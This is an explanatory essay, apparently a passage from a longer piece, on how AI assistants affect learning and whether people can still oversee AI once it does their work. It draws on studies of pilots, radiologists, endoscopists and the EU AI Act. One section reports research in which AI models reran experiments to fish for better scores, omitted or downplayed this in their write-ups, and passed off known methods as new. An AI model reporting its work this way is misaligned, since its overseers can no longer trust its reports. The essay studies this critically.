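> - **Asynchronous code** can handle many thousands of requests, but you would have to rewrite the download function.
> - **Several processes** are ideal for heavy computation, but your program does very little of that.
> - **Leaving the code as it is** means waiting a minute, which may be fine if you run the program once a month.

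A week later, the user has to speed up the analysis of 200 texts already on disk, which takes heavy computation. A user who worked through the first reply knows the general rule and has applied it once. But they had to choose between threads and asynchronous code without advice, and could have chosen badly or given up.

The second reply explains when processes are the right choice, so its reader is well prepared for the new problem. This depends on the assistant correctly guessing which mistake the reader would make. If it had warned against buying a faster computer, the reader would know nothing about processes. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people also learned less when the AI contrasted its choice with a random alternative, though the difference was only marginally significant.

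The third reply covers the most options, and it is the only one that includes the question of whether the program needs to be faster. However, readers have to notice for themselves that the choice between threads and processes depends on whether the program is waiting or computing. A busy reader could take the first item on the list and learn no more than they would from "use a thread pool".

For most working programmers, the second reply is probably the best of the three. It gives the answer in the first sentence and adds only 38 words after that. The experiment with exercises somewhat supports this choice, but its participants weren't trying to finish a job.

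### What it costs to hold back

Reading 38 extra words takes about ten seconds, or 17 minutes over 100 questions. In the earlier invented example, the person saved 500 minutes on 100 questions but lost ten hours to a mistake they had missed. If extra sentences like these prevented one such mistake in every 36 sets of 100 questions, they would save as much time as they take to read. A reply that only gives hints takes far more of the user's time, because the user has to do the work, and may lose most of the 500 minutes.

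Frustration is another drawback. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion felt less competent and less free than those who immediately saw it contrasted with the usual choice. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned. Buçinca and colleagues think much more friction is acceptable in a classroom than at work, where people have decisions to make.

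Besides discouraging weaker learners, withholding answers can make them more dependent on the system, according to research cited by Maier and colleagues. Similarly, INSEAD Knowledge reports that warning expert chess players that a position was critical gave them more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move, while less experienced players benefited less. Such a warning is little use to a player who can't tell what is going on in the position.

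But weak students do not always need ready answers. In *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students excluded ready answers and focused on strategy and reflection. The mentoring helped students manage their own learning, but this result is about study habits and doesn't show whether they understood their subjects better.

Users can also leave an assistant that withholds answers. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and another member of staff made sure that pupils did not open other programs, but nobody does this at home. Suppose 60% of pupils switched from the hint-giving assistant to one that gives answers and scored 27% on the exam, while those who stayed scored 32%. The average would be 29%, so a milder design that nobody abandoned would do better overall if its users scored 30%, even though each of them would learn less than with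 the hints. These figures are only an illustration, but they show why a short map underneath an answer might protect more people than a refusal.

### Study modes in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each offer a mode for people who want to learn: Study Mode in ChatGPT, Guided Learning in Gemini and Learning Mode in Claude. Maier and colleagues say all three rely on guiding questions and support for the learner's own reasoning. That makes them more like GPT Tutor than a domain map.

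GPT Tutor's results may not carry over to chatbots' study modes. Teachers gave GPT Tutor the solutions and common mistakes for each exercise, but a student's own question comes without that information. This matters less for school maths with better models, but they still lack information about what a particular class usually gets wrong. Students can also leave study modes. When OpenAI launched its version in July 2025, users could turn it on and off during a conversation.

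Fan looked for studies of what students learn from any of these modes and found none published by mid-2026. She cites a 2025 comparison in which language models, even when instructed to teach, only marginally matched how well an established tutoring program adapts to its students. The model that followed instructions best tended to give overly direct feedback. Newer models may do better, but asking a model to act as a tutor does not guarantee that it will act as one.

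A programmer trying to speed up a slow program before a deadline is unlikely to turn on a study mode, and people who do turn one on already want to learn.

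## Does human oversight of AI depend on people's own domain knowledge?

A programmer who never turns on a study mode may still have to approve code that an assistant wrote. The programmer's *oversight capacity* is the ability to notice, understand and correct what an AI system gets wrong. The argument that answer-first assistants weaken this capacity goes like this:

1. People who supervise an AI system have to notice its errors.
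2. They notice an error when the output conflicts with something they expected.
3. Their expectations come from a mental model of the subject.
4. People build that model, and keep it usable, mainly by doing the work.
5. AI systems now do more and more of the work.
6. So the more people rely on AI, the less able they become to supervise it.

Few people would dispute that AI is taking over more work. The other steps in the argument are less certain, and psychologists debated them long before language models existed.

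### Bainbridge's control rooms

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes a similar argument about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automated processes because they thought human operators were unreliable, but kept the operators to watch the automatic controls and take over if something went wrong. An operator who has to take over is probably facing an unusual fault, and so needs more skill than before, but skills fade without use. A once-expert operator may overcorrect, make the process oscillate, and be unable to tell whether the fault or the correction caused the oscillation.

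Bainbridge thought that people develop knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching would not replace practice. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had often run them by hand. She reported a concern that the plants depended on those people's skills, which later operators could not be expected to have.

Bainbridge also doubted that anyone could do the monitoring. People cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. If a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for certain decisions, the person monitoring it has what she called an "impossible task", because it is unclear how a human can judge which of the computer's decisions to accept.

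Her remedies included letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift and having them practice on simulators. She wrote that if a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if other methods are more efficient. A domain map gives an assistant's user a similar chance to follow a recommendation.

Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and industrial experience, not on a new experiment. Later researchers tested the difficulty in experiments and called it the *out-of-the-loop problem*. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a computer adviser for a navigation task and then made the adviser fail. Those who had left the decisions entirely to the adviser were slower to decide for themselves afterwards. They had taken in the relevant information but understood it less well.

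Someone who knows a subject perfectly can still lose touch with the present situation. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Oversight also depends on attention. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found that people with several tasks often missed the failures of a consistently reliable automatic system, but did well when watching it was their only task. So some failures of oversight have little to do with knowledge, and more teaching would not fix them.

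### How much knowledge does it take to notice a mistake?

Some mistakes are obvious to almost anyone. If a programmer follows advice to use a thread pool to analyse 200 texts and the job still takes a minute, the programmer can tell from a clock that the advice failed. Skemp's pupil, who got 0.08 for 4.8 divided by 0.6, could have caught his mistake without knowing how to do the division, as long as he knew that dividing by a number below 1 gives a larger answer. A supervisor may therefore need only a rougher mental model than someone who does the work.

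Other mistakes look just like correct answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on doctors who work with AI, including a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25%, and the very experienced 46%.

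This is direct evidence that people who know a subject catch more of an AI system's errors, although experienced radiologists may also just be more willing to disagree. Knowledge can still give little protection, since even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time. In another trial in Sánchez's review, a model's wrong advice misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

### Airline pilots without their computers

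Pilots have worked with automation for decades, so they are a good group for studying skill loss. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, but only two of them at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot how to steer switched off.

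The pilots still flew well by hand. During arrivals without these aids, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. The type of automation made no significant difference.

The pilots had more trouble without the computer that tracks the aircraft's position and moves the flight on to its next stage. Only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all could operate the older navigation equipment, so Casner and colleagues blamed the errors on pilots losing track of where they were and what came next. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner said in Inside Science.

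The experimenters also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally announce them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

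Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but many did not deal with it well. Twelve followed the lagging altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their altitude, including all five who had not checked the other altimeters. When the airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots came close enough to stalling to set off the stall warning. So oversight requires handling an error as well as noticing it, and the handling may suffer more. An assistant's user may find errors harder to notice than these pilots did, because a wrong answer about threads does not come with a second, conflicting reading.

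Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, with no earlier score and no comparison group, so they could not show that automation caused the weaknesses. They found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). They suggest that pilots keep the skill if they follow the flight mentally while the computer navigates, but they tested only 16 pilots. They also describe a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer that compared pilots' skills before and after four months without flying. The pilots kept most of their control skills but lost much of their grasp of procedures. However, not flying at all is a more drastic break than supervising an autopilot.

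### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system and then used it only on some days. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

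The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, and the patients may have changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more people from their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall, but they could not adjust for everything and had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that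 AI alone was responsible.

The examinations with AI add to the doubt, because doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. Randomised trials suggest that AI should have raised the rate by about eight percentage points. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the second period's rates would be low both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that the trials exaggerate AI's benefit because doctors who are used to AI do worse in the comparison examinations without it.

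Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less focused and less motivated when the AI was off. That effect could pass quickly if they stopped using AI.

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues tested what happens after AI is taken away (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

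| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last periods after adjustment, so Pedersen and colleagues found no sign that doctors had gained or lost skill. But the experienced doctors' results are also consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to the fall in Poland. The trial also excluded growths under 5 millimetres, where AI helps most and a doctor used to AI might be most likely to miss something. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

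*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a comment on a further study, is reassuring about deskilling, while *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence inconsistent, which seems fair. Even a clear result in either direction would not show what happens to doctors' reasoning, because spotting growths on a screen relies mostly on perception.

Some steps in the oversight argument are therefore much better supported than others. There is direct evidence that experience helps people catch an AI system's errors, and that people who take finished answers sometimes learn less. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the gap was widest on questions about bugs. The evidence that experienced people lose abilities they already had is weak and conflicting. The last step, that people who have let AI do their work will later miss more of its mistakes, is an inference. None of these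 studies tested whether such people catch fewer AI errors than people who kept doing the work.

### Why supervisors may not need to know the subject

Even if people do lose knowledge, oversight may not suffer, because checking a result is often much easier than producing it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 in a minute without knowing how anyone found the numbers. Similarly, a company can check a new program written by an AI by running it alongside the old one for a week and comparing the results.

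When people cannot check something, another AI system may be able to. Suppose an assistant makes four mistakes in 100 answers, and a second system catches three quarters of them, leaving one. A third system that independently catches three quarters of the remaining mistakes would reduce the rate to one in 400 answers. Human reviewers get tired, and few are that thorough.

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, a panel of referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. Hales and colleagues then rewrote it in a form that a computer can check step by step, and finished in 2014. The core of the checking program is small enough for people to inspect, and anyone who trusts the program can accept such a proof without following it. AI systems can now write proofs in this form.

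Human supervisors can also make results worse. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of AI in open-ended diagnosis. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A rule that a doctor must approve every diagnosis might therefore add errors. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced scan-reading work by 44%. On this view, society would do better to pay for good tests and checking systems than to ask people to maintain knowledge that adds little.

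### What the checking leaves to people

This case is strong wherever someone can state exactly what a correct result would be. The diagnosis trial had an answer key, which hospitals lack. Even where someone can write such a statement, it is easy to get wrong. Suppose an AI writes a program to sort a list of names, with a proof that its output is always in alphabetical order. The proof checker accepts the proof, but the program returns an empty list every time, and an empty list has no names out of order. The person who set the requirement should have added that the output must contain the same names as the input.

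Another AI system might well point out the omission. But the estimate of one mistake in 400 answers assumed that the systems fail independently. If the third system misses exactly what the second missed, the rate stays at one in 100. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, used models from three companies to analyse a survey partly because models from one family can share errors. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are also weakening.

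People also have to judge whether an AI's account of its own work is fair. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent an AI training method that would match a recent human one neither had seen. After an adjustment for training time, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up.

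Picking the best of many runs can make a useless method look good. If its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average be almost two points above its true level. A supervisor who doesn't know that scores vary this way won't think to ask how many runs there were.

The write-ups also presented old ideas as new. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue, but omitted that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training, but did not mention having done so. A reader who did not know the earlier research could have accepted all of this. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which would remove much of the benefit of using it.

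The problem may be worse in open-ended work than in the tasks that researchers usually test. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that benchmarks for AI research cover narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, so someone who knew only the index would have expected better work from them.

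Finally, people have to decide what matters, such as whether a slow program needs to be faster at all.

Choosing what to prove, questioning a summary and setting priorities probably depend more on knowing how a subject is laid out than on being able to carry out every step. If so, a supervisor needs something like survey knowledge, and a good domain map could provide some of it. Bainbridge would have doubted that people can get this knowledge without practice. The Middlebury students learned facts about new topics partly from ChatGPT's explanations, which is some evidence against her view, but they did not supervise anything.

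### What EU law requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or grade exams. Under Article 14, the companies that make these systems have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to notice when it behaves abnormally
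- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

These measures must be proportionate to the risk and the circumstances. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

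Article 26 of the Act requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people. Deployers must also monitor how the system works.

Neither article specifies how an organisation should test an overseer's competence or requires overseers to keep practising the work without AI. The Act's preamble mentions AI literacy in particular, but the doctors in Sánchez's review had AI literacy training and still accepted wrong advice. An organisation could reasonably take "competence" to include knowledge of medicine or recruitment, though the Act does not state this explicitly.

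Companies do not yet have to meet these requirements. They were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). Even then, the oversight duties will not apply to a programmer who asks a chatbot about threads, because that is not a high-risk use.

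### When few newcomers learn the work

Article 26 also depends on organisations being able to find competent people. A profession can run short of them even if none of its members loses any skill. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members who know how to do the work without AI. Careers last 40 years, so 25 people retire each year and 25 newcomers replace them. Then AI takes over most of the junior tasks, and only 10 newcomers a year learn to do the work without it. The number of skilled people falls to 925 after five years, which hardly anyone notices, then to 700 after 20 years and 400 after 40.

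According to the Bjorks' theory, an expert who gets out of practice should relearn faster than a beginner learns. An employer can also arrange practice, as Bainbridge suggested. But a profession that has lost most of its experts has to train new ones from the beginning, with fewer people to teach them. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, because the break-even rule for using an aid leaves out costs to others.

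The evidence that this has started is indirect. Fan cites studies that found declines in junior hiring at firms that adopted AI. Fewer junior jobs would mean fewer people learning on the job, but the studies did not measure what anyone knew. Newcomers might also learn faster with AI.

For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. Their decision to use AI for a task most often depended on whether they could check the result. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do." This rule is sensible, but anyone who follows it has to learn new things without AI. Bastos and Ribeiro argue that AI encourages shallow learning, which makes it harder to develop the judgement that employers increasingly want. They relied on what a few people said about themselves and did not test anyone's judgement.

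Experienced developers do not all follow that rule. Choudhuri and colleagues asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they could not do before, and 37% described work that had been beyond their reach or impractical. They must be poorly placed to check some of that work. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge. This is a prediction, since the survey did not measure judgement, and many of the developers also said they were learning new skills with AI.

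Professions have recovered lost skills before. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when GPS seemed to have made it unnecessary, and resumed in 2015 because of concerns about attacks on computer systems. The method had not changed, so the textbooks were still correct. Programming and medicine change much faster, so people who wanted to relearn them after 20 years might have to rely on the AI systems they were hoping to check.
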